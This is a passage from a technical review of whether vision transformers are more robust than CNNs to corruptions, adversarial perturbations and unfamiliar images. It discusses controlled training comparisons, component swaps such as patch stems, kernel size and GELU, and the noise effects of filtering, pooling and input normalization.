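A small radius means that the embedding hardly moves when the image is perturbed. On all three datasets, the ViTs had smaller radii than the ResNets they were paired with for all nine perturbations, which included JPEG compression, noise and several kinds of blur.

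This consistency suggests that some of the transformer advantage survives when the models share training data, although the models in each pair were similar rather than equal in size. The measure can also mislead, because a model that packs all its images into a small region of the embedding space will have small radii even if it mixes up the classes. Liu and colleagues found that, within a single model, accuracy fell roughly linearly as the radius grew. But they measured classification accuracy under perturbation only for two transformers, so their results don't show how much accuracy the CLIP ResNets lose by comparison.

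The same study shows that pre-training affects the pattern too. CLIP and Meta's DINO v2, which was trained on 142 million images without captions, both come as a ViT-L/14. DINO v2 did better under JPEG compression, with an average radius on ImageNet of 0.038 against 0.084 for CLIP. CLIP did better under defocus blur, with 0.108 against 0.146. Larger models were generally less stable than smaller ones in the CLIP family, but more stable in the DINO v2 family. A model's robustness therefore can't be inferred from its architecture or size without considering how it was trained.

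In *Robust Onion*, Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026) studied the same question in object detectors that find whatever objects a text prompt names. They measured the share of its clean performance that each detector keeps on degraded images. One detector, GLEE, has versions with a ResNet or a transformer as the backbone, the part that extracts image features. Under the same training framework, the transformer versions were more robust. Across all the detectors, those with similar backbones had similar robustness even when their other components differed. The amount of pre-training data correlated only weakly to moderately with robustness (0.22 to 0.42, depending on the degradation and dataset).

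Pathak and colleagues conclude that the backbone matters far more than extensive pre-training, but their own results make it risky to repeat that conclusion uncritically. The GLEE transformers are larger than the GLEE ResNet, and total detector size correlated with robustness at 0.66 to 0.78. Training also mattered in some cases. Under pixelation, GLEE-Plus kept 82% of its performance after its first training stage and 70% after its third. Fine-tuning on clean images from COCO, the dataset used for the test, raised the share kept from 35% to 55% for RegionCLIP, which has a ResNet backbone. For FIBER-B, a transformer, it rose only from 62% to 63%, so the gap between the two detectors shrank from 27 points to 8.

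## Training both families alike and exchanging their parts

Surveys of released models can match models on size and clean accuracy, but they can't change how the models were trained. Researchers can instead train a CNN and a transformer from scratch on the same images and then vary the recipe. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) did this with ImageNet alone, which rules out pre-training as an explanation for any difference in robustness.

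The experiment compared ResNet-50, which has about 25 million weights, with DeiT-S (a small data-efficient image transformer), a ViT with about 22 million. Both networks trained for 100 passes over the data, and at first each kept most of its usual training recipe. ResNet-50 used stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, a learning rate that dropped tenfold at three set points, and no regularization except weight decay. DeiT-S used AdamW, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, with a smoothly falling learning rate and three strong augmentations. RandAug applies random distortions, MixUp blends two images and their labels, and CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another.

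ResNet-50 reached a clean accuracy of 76.9% and DeiT-S reached 76.8%. A difference in robustness between them therefore can't be due to clean accuracy, though it could still be due to the training recipe.

### Patch attacks and augmentation

The Texture Patch Attack covers up to 10% of an image with four textured patches optimized to cause a mistake. DeiT-S classified 47.7% of the attacked images correctly, and ResNet-50 only 19.7%. Bai and colleagues suspected that augmentation explained the difference, since CutMix already trains a network on images containing foreign patches. They retrained ResNet-50 with different combinations of DeiT's augmentations. The table also gives their results on unfamiliar images. Figures are accuracies in per cent, except those for ImageNet-C, which are errors, so lower is better.

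| Network and augmentation | Clean | Patch attack | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C error | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 76.9 | 19.7 | 3.2 | 57.9 | 8.3 |
| ResNet-50, RandAug and MixUp | 75.7 | 31.7 | 6.3 | 52.3 | 10.8 |
| ResNet-50, RandAug and CutMix | 76.7 | 52.4 | 6.3 | 56.3 | 7.1 |
| ResNet-50, MixUp and CutMix | 77.1 | 39.8 | 6.1 | 55.1 | 8.8 |
| ResNet-50, all three | 76.4 | 48.6 | 5.5 | 54.0 | 9.1 |
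| DeiT-S, all three | 76.8 | 47.7 | 12.2 | 48.0 | 13.0 |

With all three augmentations, ResNet-50 reaches 48.6% under the patch attack. Adding and subtracting that figure splits the raw gap of 28.0 points:

$$47.7 - 19.7 = \underbrace{(48.6 - 19.7)}_{\text{augmentation: } +28.9} + \underbrace{(47.7 - 48.6)}_{\text{architecture: } -0.9}.$$

Augmentation accounts for slightly more than the whole gap. The remaining −0.9 may not be due purely to architecture, because this experiment varied only the augmentation and the two networks may still have differed in optimizer. CutMix produced most of the gain, raising ResNet-50 to 49.1% on its own and to 52.4% with RandAug. When the attack used ten patches instead of four, the ResNet-50 trained with both augmentations scored 34.5%, 5.6 points better than DeiT-S.

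Training with CutMix is close to training on the attack's perturbation, so these scores are weak evidence about intrinsic robustness. They do show that it would have been badly wrong to credit the 28 points in the raw comparison to attention.

### The gap that remains on unfamiliar images

The same procedure gives a different result on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C, where no ResNet-50 in the table performs nearly as well as DeiT-S. Bai and colleagues call their ImageNet-C figure mCE, but it is probably a plain average error that hasn't been divided by AlexNet's errors, since their ordinary ResNet-50 scores 57.9 rather than the usual 76.7.

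The size of the remaining gap depends on which ResNet-50 stands in for "the CNN with the transformer's training". One candidate is the fully aligned version, which uses AdamW, the smooth schedule and all three augmentations. It scores 4.5% on ImageNet-A and 55.6 on ImageNet-C. The other is the best-tuned version, for which the researchers tried one recipe change at a time and kept whatever helped. It uses SGD, the smooth schedule, RandAug and MixUp, and scores 6.3% and 52.3. The two versions split the gap as follows, in points:

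| Test | Raw gap | Recipe (best-tuned) | Architecture (best-tuned) | Recipe (fully aligned) | Architecture (fully aligned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 9.0 | 3.1 | 5.9 | 1.3 | 7.7 |
| ImageNet-C | 9.9 | 5.6 | 4.3 | 2.3 | 7.6 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 4.7 | 2.5 | 2.2 | −0.1 | 4.8 |

On ImageNet-C, architecture explains 43% of the gap by one calculation and 77% by the other. Much of the difference between these estimates comes from AdamW, which suits transformers but not ResNet-50. Switching ResNet-50 from SGD to AdamW, without strong augmentation, raised its ImageNet-C error from 56.9 to 59.3. A fully aligned recipe therefore puts ResNet-50 at a disadvantage. Pinto and colleagues objected instead that the shortened training handicapped DeiT.

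"Best-tuned" also means best on a particular test. RandAug with MixUp gives the lowest ImageNet-C error but only 31.7% accuracy under the patch attack. RandAug with CutMix is best under that attack but barely helps on ImageNet-C. The researchers chose the best recipe using the robustness tests themselves, which favours the ResNet, although the chosen network's clean accuracy is 1.1 points lower than DeiT-S's.

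Architecture still has some effect either way. The same ordering held for a smaller pair, ResNet-18 and a reduced DeiT with about 10 million weights. Bai and colleagues attributed the effect to the transformer's "self-attention-like architectures" and ran three more tests of that idea.

### Distillation, a hybrid and longer training

In distillation, a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's output probabilities. If DeiT-S's robustness came from something it had learned, a ResNet-50 student might learn it too. The student matched its teacher on clean images (76.7%) but scored 5.2% on ImageNet-A and 54.2 on ImageNet-C, slightly better than the fully aligned ResNet-50 trained without a teacher. When that ResNet-50 was the teacher, a DeiT-S student scored 10.9% and 49.3, far better than its teacher. In both cases the student performed much like other networks of its architecture. This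 fits an architectural explanation, though it doesn't point to attention in particular. Distillation also trains the student to agree with the teacher only on training images, and two networks that agree there can still differ on a sketch or a foggy photograph.

Bai and colleagues came closer to testing the transformer's parts with their hybrid, a network of about 21 million weights that fed the output of ResNet-18's convolutional stages into a small DeiT. Trained with DeiT's recipe, it beat ResNet-50 by 1.1 points on ImageNet-A and 2.5 points on Stylized-ImageNet, but did less well than DeiT-S. Measured from the fully aligned ResNet-50, it closed about a seventh of the gap to DeiT-S on ImageNet-A and half of it on Stylized-ImageNet. They took the gains as a sign that transformer blocks are essential. But the hybrid had plenty of attention and still fell short of DeiT-S, and one thing it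 lacked was the transformer's stem.

The last test used DeiT's normal schedule of 300 passes for both families.

| Network | Clean | Stylized-ImageNet | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.1 | 9.5 | 50.3 | 8.8 |
| ResNet-101 | 80.2 | 11.9 | 45.8 | 17.6 |
| DeiT-S | 79.9 | 15.1 | 42.8 | 19.2 |
| ResNet-200 | 82.1 | 13.6 | 40.8 | 23.8 |
| DeiT-B | 81.8 | 17.9 | 38.0 | 27.9 |

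DeiT-S now had higher clean accuracy than ResNet-50, which is similar in size, so Bai and colleagues preferred to compare it with ResNet-101, which matches its accuracy but has twice as many weights. On ImageNet-A, DeiT-S leads ResNet-50 by 10.4 points and ResNet-101 by 1.6. On ImageNet-C, the leads are 7.5 and 3.0 points. The transformers are ahead in every comparison, but the estimated advantage depends heavily on whether one matches size or clean accuracy, and one can't match both here.

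### One activation function under adversarial training

AutoAttack at $\epsilon = 4/255$ reduced both DeiT-S and ResNet-50 to 0% accuracy when they had been trained without adversarial examples. At a radius of 0.001, about a quarter of one step on the 0 to 255 scale, DeiT-S kept 22.1% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 17.8%. Bai and colleagues therefore trained both networks adversarially, using a single attack step per image to save compute.

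Aligning the recipes was harder here. DeiT's augmentations and the attack together made the training images too difficult, and DeiT-S had about 4% accuracy under a five-step PGD attack. Gradually increasing the augmentation over the first ten epochs raised this to about 44%. ResNet-50 collapsed when trained with AdamW and became unstable with the strong augmentations.

What did help ResNet-50 was a change of activation function, the simple nonlinear function that a network applies to each value between layers. ResNets use ReLU and transformers usually use GELU:

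$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0,z), \qquad \mathrm{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The two curves look alike, but the slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, while that of GELU changes smoothly. Adversarial training relies heavily on gradients, and earlier work had suggested that the jump weakens it. These are the results in per cent, with PGD run for 100 steps:

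| Network | Recipe | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | CNN | 66.77 | 32.26 | 26.41 |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | CNN | 67.38 | 40.27 | 35.51 |
| DeiT-S with GELU | Transformer, gradual augmentation | 66.50 | 40.32 | 35.50 |
| DeiT-S with GELU | CNN | 59.9 | 31.9 | not reported |

Switching ResNet-50's activation function to GELU raised its accuracy under AutoAttack by 9.1 points, level with DeiT-S. Bai and colleagues concluded that CNNs can be as robust as transformers if they "properly adopt Transformers' training recipes". But an activation function is one of the operations a network performs, so it belongs to the architecture, and the ResNet's optimizer, schedule and augmentation stayed the same. The architecture effect is −0.01 points only if GELU counts as part of the recipe. Otherwise, the original ResNet-50 has a 9.1-point disadvantage that replacing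 one component removes.

The two GELU networks also tie only when each is trained with its own recipe. When both are trained with the CNN recipe, the GELU version of ResNet-50 leads DeiT-S by 8.4 points under PGD.

The gain from GELU does not carry over to every setting. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) adversarially trained the smaller ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a different training method and tested it with AutoAttack at $8/255$. The model scored 51.37% with ReLU and 51.69% with GELU, a negligible difference. Other smooth functions did worse than ReLU, including Swish (48.08%) and ELU (43.11%).

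Yu and colleagues argue that what matters is how sharply the function bends, measured by the largest value of its second derivative. For GELU that is about 0.8, and for ReLU it is effectively infinite. They tried adjustable functions such as

$$\sigma(x) = \frac{x}{1+e^{-\alpha x}},$$

whose largest second derivative is $\alpha/2$, and found the best robustness between 4 and 10. At a value of 7 this function scored 54.79%. The peak appeared in the same range for two networks and three methods of adversarial training, which makes it more credible, although each setting had only one run. Their explanation is that too little or too much bending sharpens the loss surface, but they measured that sharpness on networks trained without attacks.

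Smoothness alone is therefore not enough to explain the jump that Bai and colleagues saw. The gain was nine points in one study and a third of a point in the other. The studies differ in dataset, network, attack size and training method, and neither shows which of these explains the difference in gains.

### Testing the attention explanation

If a single component can erase the difference under adversarial training, something similar might be true of corruptions and unfamiliar images. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2022) tested this by giving a ResNet parts of the transformer other than attention. Two of the researchers had worked on the earlier study and now questioned its claim that attention explained the transformer's advantage. If the other parts closed the gap, attention could not be necessary for the transformer's robustness.

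Every network at this scale used DeiT's 300-pass training recipe and close to DeiT-S's 4.6 billion operations per image. The starting points were four modified ResNets built on depth-wise convolution, which filters each channel separately and so needs less computation. This left room for more channels and blocks. The first network (DW) keeps the usual ResNet block, which reduces the number of channels and then increases it again. The second (Inverted) increases the number first and then reduces it. The other two move the spatial filter to the start of the inverted block (Up) or to its end (Down).

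These four starting networks already matched DeiT-S on clean images, with accuracies between 79.6% and 80.0%. They also matched or beat it on ImageNet-Sketch, and on ImageNet-R they either beat it or came within a point of it. The gap left to explain was on Stylized-ImageNet and on ImageNet-C, where their errors ranged from 47.7 to 50.1, compared with 42.8 for DeiT-S.

The first exchange was the stem. A ResNet stem shrinks the image fourfold in each direction using overlapping filters and pooling. The researchers replaced it with a ViT stem that uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The effects were:

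| Starting network | Clean | ImageNet-C error | Stylized-ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DW | 79.7 → 78.5 | 50.1 → 44.3 | 10.6 → 17.0 | 41.3 → 44.8 | 29.1 → 32.0 |
| Inverted | 80.0 → 77.9 | 47.7 → 42.5 | 10.8 → 17.2 | 41.9 → 44.9 | 29.4 → 32.4 |
| Up | 79.7 → 77.9 | 47.9 → 43.9 | 12.9 → 17.0 | 42.9 → 44.6 | 30.8 → 32.0 |
| Down | 79.6 → 78.0 | 49.0 → 43.8 | 12.1 → 16.2 | 42.5 → 43.8 | 29.5 → 30.6 |

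Corruption error fell by 4.0 to 5.8 points, closing most of the gap to DeiT-S. Clean accuracy also fell, by 1.2 to 2.1 points, so the gain in robustness can't be a by-product of a generally better classifier.

Cutting the image into patches does not by itself lower corruption error. With 4-pixel patches, which shrink the image as much as the ResNet stem does, the error rose by about a point in three of the four networks. With 8-pixel patches it fell by 1.6 to 2.8 points. But the larger patches change more than the first layer, because most of the network then works on a coarser grid and Wang and colleagues added blocks to keep the computation equal.

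They also tried a stem of four small convolutions, each halving the image, which gives the same sixteenfold reduction as the large patches. Accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet rose about as much as with patches, to between 16.2% and 16.9%. Corruption error barely improved on average and stayed between 46.2 and 49.0. The coarser grid may therefore explain the gain on stylized images, while the gain on corruptions seems to need the wide filter. A wide linear filter can average out noise from individual pixels, an explanation that Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025) develop in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*.

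Kim and colleagues also partially replicate this result. They trained ResNet-50s on five small datasets and found that larger stem filters improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. Their evidence from released ViTs is less convincing. For a base-size ViT trained on ImageNet, going from 16-pixel to 32-pixel patches lowered accuracy under noise from 62.21% to 58.44%. They count the larger patch as more robust because that model rose 506 places among 1,174 models when noise was added, while the 16-pixel model rose 375. Both models kept about 78% of their clean accuracy, so by that measure the larger patch brought no benefit. The advantage of larger patches probably doesn't continue much beyond 16 pixels.

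### Kernel size, fewer layers and the combined network

Wang and colleagues enlarged the depth-wise filters step by step from 3 by 3 to 13 by 13 to imitate the wide reach of self-attention. Robustness and clean accuracy generally improved, but the gains shrank at the largest sizes. *The Counterattack of CNNs in Self-Supervised Learning* found a similar trend for CNNs trained without labels.

In that 2023 study, 15 by 15 filters gave slightly lower clean accuracy than 9 by 9 filters but noticeably better robustness.

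The third change was to remove layers. A ResNet block has three activation layers and three normalization layers, and a transformer block has fewer. Wang and colleagues kept one of each. In the Up network, this lowered corruption error from 47.9 to 45.0 and raised accuracy on ImageNet-R from 42.9% to 47.2%. The benefit depended on which activation they kept, not just on having fewer layers. Keeping only the first activation in that block, instead of the second, cut clean accuracy to 67.8% and raised corruption error to 65.0. The activation worked best after the convolution that widens the channels.

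Combining all three changes gave these networks, none of which contains attention:

| Network | Clean | ImageNet-C error | Stylized-ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 79.8 | 42.8 | 16.2 | 41.9 | 29.1 |
| DW, all changes | 79.4 | 42.3 | 18.6 | 45.9 | 33.0 |
| Inverted, all changes | 79.0 | 42.1 | 19.5 | 45.9 | 32.8 |
| Up, all changes | 79.2 | 40.9 | 20.2 | 48.7 | 35.2 |
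| Down, all changes | 79.9 | 41.6 | 19.3 | 46.0 | 32.8 |
| Up, without the patch stem | 81.4 | 42.9 | 15.8 | 48.3 | 33.8 |

All four combined networks beat DeiT-S on all four robustness tests. The margin on ImageNet-C is small for the DW network, but over three training runs its error averaged 41.7, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The Up network averaged 41.2. Larger versions mostly beat DeiT-B too, but that comparison is less well matched because the larger CNNs used ConvNeXt's recipe.

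The Up network in the last row, which has larger filters and fewer layers but an ordinary stem, nearly equals DeiT-S on corruptions and has 1.6 points higher clean accuracy. The patch stem is therefore not the only way to close the gap. In the Up network, the patch stem alone lowers corruption error by 4.0 points and the other two changes together lower it by 5.0, but all three lower it by 7.0 rather than 9.0, so a component's effect depends on the rest of the design.

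The exception is ImageNet-A, where DeiT-S scored 19.9%, the combined networks between 11.8% and 14.0%, and ResNet-50 7.0%. When the researchers enlarged the test images from 224 to 320 pixels, DeiT-S rose to 23.6% and the best combined network to 22.3%. They suspect that objects in ImageNet-A are smaller than usual, which would disadvantage networks whose design discards fine detail. That doesn't explain why DeiT-S, which has the same patch size, does so much better at the normal resolution, and attention may well contribute to its lead.

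### Components and families

These experiments refute the claim that a network needs attention to be as robust as DeiT-S to corruptions, stylized images, renditions and sketches. They don't show that attention contributes nothing, because two designs can reach the same robustness by different means. Wang and colleagues added other parts to a CNN until it matched DeiT-S. To test whether attention contributes to DeiT-S's robustness, someone would have to remove it and leave the rest of the network unchanged.

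Wang and colleagues' results also weaken the idea that a network's family, CNN or transformer, explains its robustness. Their paper lists two further networks of about the same computational cost, the transformer Swin-T and the CNN ConvNeXt-T. Swin-T has an ImageNet-C error of 48.4, close to the unmodified depth-wise ResNets, and ConvNeXt-T has 41.6. The two transformers, Swin-T and DeiT-S, differ by 5.6 points, while DeiT-S and ConvNeXt-T differ by only 1.2. The networks' training recipes may not be identical, but family predicts little about robustness at this scale.

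Results for much larger filters agree. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested RepLKNet, a CNN with filters of up to 31 by 31. Its mCE was 36.5, against 45.5 for the large ViT, and it slightly surpassed that ViT on ImageNet-A, the test where Wang's networks fell short. Both were released models pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, but each had its own training recipe, so the comparison supports the general point but doesn't isolate the effect of filter size.

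No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the full exchange of parts under one recipe. Comparisons of whole families still give mixed results. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared OpenAI's CLIP models, which share their training data, and found the ViTs well ahead of the ResNets in clean accuracy and robustness to corruption. The size-matched survey by Hesse and colleagues also favoured transformers. Neither result conflicts with the component experiments, because typical ViTs differ from typical CNNs in their stems, activations and normalization as well as in attention. The CLIP study found no consistent effect of patch size, which is another reason not to treat the 16-pixel stem as a general rule.

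*Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) reports no significant difference between CNNs and ViTs trained only on ImageNet when they were tested on another kind of unfamiliar image, objects broken up into short fragments. The CNNs averaged 32.49% and the ViTs 31.24%.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, suppressed shape, texture and colour separately instead of setting them against each other. They found that CNNs depend mainly on local shape, and that newer training methods or designs such as ConvNeXt and ViTs reduce this dependence. The gains from larger patches and filters on Stylized-ImageNet could therefore come from depending less on small local shapes, though Wang and colleagues did not test this.

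The attribution to attention has outlived the evidence against it. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, a theoretical paper

 published in 2026, still summarizes the results of Bai and colleagues by crediting self-attention for the transformer's better performance on unfamiliar images.

A direct test would change only the operation that mixes information between patches. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *RNN as Linear Transformer* by comparing self-attention with Mamba, a selective state-space model, and with linear attention, an approximation that omits the softmax and needs less computation. They trained the networks with the same self-supervised method, DINO, and measured how well each network's feature maps separated the main object from the background. Self-attention did best, followed by Mamba and then linear attention. Cleaner separation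 might make a network less sensitive to unfamiliar backgrounds, but the feature maps came from ordinary images, so this measure doesn't show how accurate the networks are on altered ones.

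## How filtering, pooling and weight sharing change sensitivity to perturbations

Replacing a network's stem can change its corruption error by several points, but such experiments don't explain why. One can calculate how some fixed operations change a perturbation. These calculations are exact for single layers and very simple networks, and become less reliable for deep networks with trained weights.

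### Wide filters and random noise

A stem filter computes a weighted sum of the pixels under it. Suppose each pixel carries independent Gaussian noise $\eta_i$ with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Because the filter is linear, its output is the clean output plus $\sum_i w_i\eta_i$, and because the noise values are independent, their variances add up:

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_i w_i\eta_i\Big) = \sigma^2\sum_i w_i^2.$$

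Kim and colleagues call the factor $\gamma=\sum_i w_i^2$ the noise gain. A filter that averages $k$ by $k$ pixels has $k^2$ weights of $1/k^2$ each, so its gain is $1/k^2$, or 1/256 for a 16-pixel patch and 1/1,024 for a 32-pixel patch. Doubling the patch width cuts the noise energy to a quarter and halves the typical error.

To cover more than plain averages, Kim and colleagues assume that the filter is low-pass, meaning that it responds less to fine patterns than to coarse ones. If $\widehat K_k(\omega)$ is the filter's response to a pattern of spatial frequency $\omega$, they require constants $\beta,\delta>0$ such that

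$$|\widehat K_k(\omega)| \le (1+\beta k\|\omega\|)^{-1-\delta}.$$

The noise gain equals the average of $|\widehat K_k|^2$ over all frequencies. Under this assumption, a filter of width $k$ responds mainly to frequencies below roughly $1/k$, which fill an area proportional to $1/k^2$ in two dimensions. The gain is therefore at most $C/k^2$, where $C$ doesn't depend on $k$.

The benefit of large patches depends heavily on the assumption that the stem's filters are low-pass. A filter that detects edges by subtracting one pixel from its neighbour has weights of 1 and −1 and a gain of 2, whatever the patch size. The numerical check by Kim and colleagues used box and Gaussian filters, which are low-pass by design, so it doesn't show that trained stems are low-pass. Later layers can also do the averaging. The mean of four neighbouring 16-pixel averages is exactly one 32-pixel average, with the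 same noise, so a network with small patches can still get the benefit of large ones.

The released ViTs suggest that this matters. Larger patches improved the base-size model's rank under noise but not its accuracy, and this pattern is typical. The main comparison by Kim and colleagues includes nine pairs of models that differ in patch size but share a model size, resolution and type of training. The model with smaller patches was more accurate under noise in all nine pairs, and it also kept a larger share of its clean accuracy in eight. The ranking probably favours large patches because models that use them rank lower on clean images and so have more room to rise.

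Wider stem filters helped the ResNet-50s that Kim and colleagues trained from scratch and exposed to noise only at test time. Widening a ResNet's stem filter can leave the size of its feature map unchanged, but enlarging a ViT's patches reduces their number. Doubling the patch width from 16 to 32 pixels leaves 49 patches instead of 196.

A coarser grid can greatly reduce clean accuracy. *Effect of Patch Size on Fine-Tuning Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that balanced accuracy, the average over classes, rose on medical images from 49.51% with 64-pixel patches to 81.02% with single-pixel patches. But at another resolution, patches of one or two pixels did worse than slightly larger ones.

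### Shrinking the image

Resizing an image with a suitable smoothing filter also averages neighbouring pixels. If each side shrinks by a factor $s$, the noise energy per remaining pixel falls to at most a constant times $1/s^2$. Going from 384 to 224 pixels gives $s = 384/224 \approx 1.71$, which leaves $1/1.71^2 \approx 0.34$ of the noise energy per pixel. This reduction applies only to noise present before resizing, not to noise that a tester adds afterwards.

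The released ViTs fit this prediction better than the one about patches. In the 12 pairs of models that Kim and colleagues list as differing in resolution, the higher-resolution version was always more accurate on clean images, but it was less accurate under noise in nine pairs. Among base-size models, the largest reversal was in a ViT with 16-pixel patches trained with the original ViT recipe. Its accuracy at 384 pixels was 84.20% on clean images and 54.91% under noise, compared with 81.79% and 60.91% at 224 pixels. For a large ViT, the difference under noise was only 0.4 points.

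### Average and max pooling

Pooling reduces a window of $m$ values to one. Average pooling returns their mean, and max pooling returns the largest. If each value has independent, zero-mean noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the error of the average has variance $\sigma^2/m$, so a 2 by 2 window leaves a quarter of the noise variance.

Max pooling tends to select the value that noise has increased most. When all the clean values in the window are equal, the expected error is positive and grows with the window size. For a 3 by 3 window, Kim and colleagues calculate an average upward error of $1.49\sigma$ and a mean squared error of $2.56\sigma^2$, compared with $0.11\sigma^2$ for average pooling. When one clean value is far above the rest, max pooling returns that value plus its noise, so the mean squared error is about $\sigma^2$.

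Average pooling reduces noise, but it can reduce the signal even more. If a window of $m$ values has a single strong value $S$ and zeros elsewhere, average pooling returns $S/m$ with a typical noise of $\sigma/\sqrt m$, which gives a signal-to-noise ratio of $S/(\sigma\sqrt m)$. Max pooling returns roughly $S$ with noise $\sigma$, so its ratio is $\sqrt m$ times higher. Average pooling works better where neighbouring values are similar, as they often are near the input, but can work worse where features are sparse.

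Kim and colleagues tested this by changing only the pooling in the stem of ResNet-50. They also tried nearest-neighbour pooling, which keeps one value from a fixed position. These are test accuracies under noise in per cent, averaged over five runs:

| Dataset | Max | Nearest neighbour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 41.8 | 42.3 | 49.3 |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 57.2 | 56.7 | 60.8 |
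| FGVC-Aircraft | 27.3 | 24.7 | 43.1 |
| Caltech-UCSD Birds | 26.1 | 25.6 | 26.8 |
| Stanford Cars | 42.2 | 46.9 | 51.2 |

Average pooling did best on all five datasets, although its lead on the bird dataset is within the variation between runs. Max pooling did about as well as nearest-neighbour pooling even though its squared error is larger when the clean values are equal, possibly because max pooling preserves strong features. In the ResNet-50-D variant, average pooling again helped on every dataset, by 0.5 to 13.3 points. Clean accuracy changed by less than 2 points, so the gain doesn't come from a generally better classifier.

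Also using average pooling in the later layers of ResNet-50 added little. This is among the best evidence in the literature for an intrinsic effect of a single component, because the networks were trained the same way and had not seen the noise. But it covers only one family of networks and small datasets of about 7,000 to 16,000 images each.

The advantage of average pooling over max pooling under adversarial perturbations depends on how one measures the perturbation's size. A perturbation of Euclidean length $\epsilon$ can move the average of $m$ values by at most $\epsilon/\sqrt m$, but it can move the maximum by up to $\epsilon$. If the perturbation can change every value by up to $\epsilon$, it can move both outputs by $\epsilon$ by raising all the values by that amount. Average pooling alone therefore offers no better worst-case guarantee under the per-pixel limit that most attacks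 use.

### A preprocessing effect that resembles pre-training

Before an image enters a network, software usually subtracts a fixed mean $\mu_c$ from each colour channel and divides by a fixed standard deviation $\sigma_c$. A perturbation $\eta_c$ in the pixels then reaches the network as $\eta_c/\sigma_c$. Suppose that the network's output moves by at most $L$ times the size of a change in its normalized input. For the raw pixels, the bound is then

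$$\|F(x+\eta)-F(x)\|_2 \le \frac{L}{\min_c \sigma_c}\,\|\eta\|_2.$$

Many supervised ViTs use 0.5 for every channel (the "Inception" constants). CLIP's smallest constant is 0.2613, so for the same $L$ CLIP's bound is $0.5/0.2613 \approx 1.91$ times as large. Someone comparing CLIP with a supervised ViT could mistake this difference for an effect of pre-training on captions. Two released ViT-B/16 models have almost the same clean accuracy, 85.29% for one that started from OpenAI's CLIP weights and 85.10% for one with supervised pre-training on ImageNet-21k. Under noise, the CLIP-initialized model scored 67.06% and the supervised one 74.50%.

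Kim and colleagues fine-tuned several sets of weights on the pet photographs with different constants. The ImageNet constants are smaller still, with a minimum of 0.224. Test accuracy under noise, in per cent, was:

| Starting weights (ViT-B/16) | CLIP constants | Inception constants | ImageNet constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, OpenAI | 70.2 | 77.3 | 58.4 |
| CLIP, trained on the public LAION-2B set | 54.0 | 75.6 | 51.4 |
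| Supervised, ImageNet | 88.2 | 89.2 | 87.9 |
| Supervised, ImageNet-21k | 91.9 | 92.6 | 92.0 |

Changing the constants raised the accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP weights by 7.1 points and that of the LAION weights by 21.6. Kim and colleagues conclude that the constants are the core reason for CLIP's weakness under noise, but the table supports only part of that claim. With their usual constants, OpenAI's CLIP weights trail the ImageNet-supervised weights by 19.0 points. With Inception constants for both, the gap is still 11.9 points, so preprocessing accounts for a little over a third of it for these weights. Changing the constants hardly affects the supervised weights, although the ratio between the bounds is the same for them.

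The bound alone also can't explain the result, because normalization multiplies the image's contrast and the noise by the same factor. Halving both $\sigma_c$ and the first layer's weights leaves the network's function unchanged, apart from a constant that the layer can absorb. A network trained from scratch could therefore compensate for a change in the constants. Fine-tuning starts from weights that suited the old constants and may work better with some constants than others. Clean accuracy also rose when the CLIP models used Inception constants.

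CLIP's ViTs have an extra normalization layer before the first transformer block. Kim and colleagues trained ViTs with and without this layer and found that top-five accuracy under noise was 76.13% with it and 68.96% without it. The layer is therefore unlikely to be the source of the weakness.

### From Gaussian noise to other corruptions

Sensor noise from counting photons follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals the brightness. In a patch of nearly constant brightness $\bar x$, the noise variance after filtering is about $\bar x\sum_i w_i^2$, so the benefit of a wide filter applies here too.

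Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, can bias the average of a patch. If it replaces each pixel with probability $q$, the average of a patch of brightness $\bar x$ moves by $q(1/2-\bar x)$ in expectation. In a dark patch with $\bar x=0.1$ and $q=0.1$, the result is too high by 0.04 on average, and averaging over more pixels does not remove this error. The median of a uniform patch stays correct as long as fewer than half the pixels are affected.

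The filter's frequency response gives a more general rule. Up to a constant factor, a perturbation $\delta$ leaves a linear filter with energy

$$\sum_\omega |\widehat K(\omega)|^2\,|\widehat\delta(\omega)|^2.$$

Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies, so a low-pass filter removes most of it. Fog and changes in brightness consist mostly of coarse patterns, which the filter lets through. Blur has already removed fine detail, and a low-pass stem can't restore it. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect a wide stem to help with every corruption in ImageNet-C, although the 16-pixel stem lowered the average error there. Kim and colleagues limit their conclusions to Gaussian noise.

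An adversary can choose a perturbation that the filter doesn't weaken. If each pixel can change by up to $\epsilon$, the output changes most when every pixel shifts by $\epsilon$ with the same sign as its weight, which moves the output by $\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. For a plain average, that sum is 1 whatever the filter's width, so an averaging filter that cuts random noise energy by a factor of 256 doesn't reduce this worst case.

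### Shift invariance and a single dot

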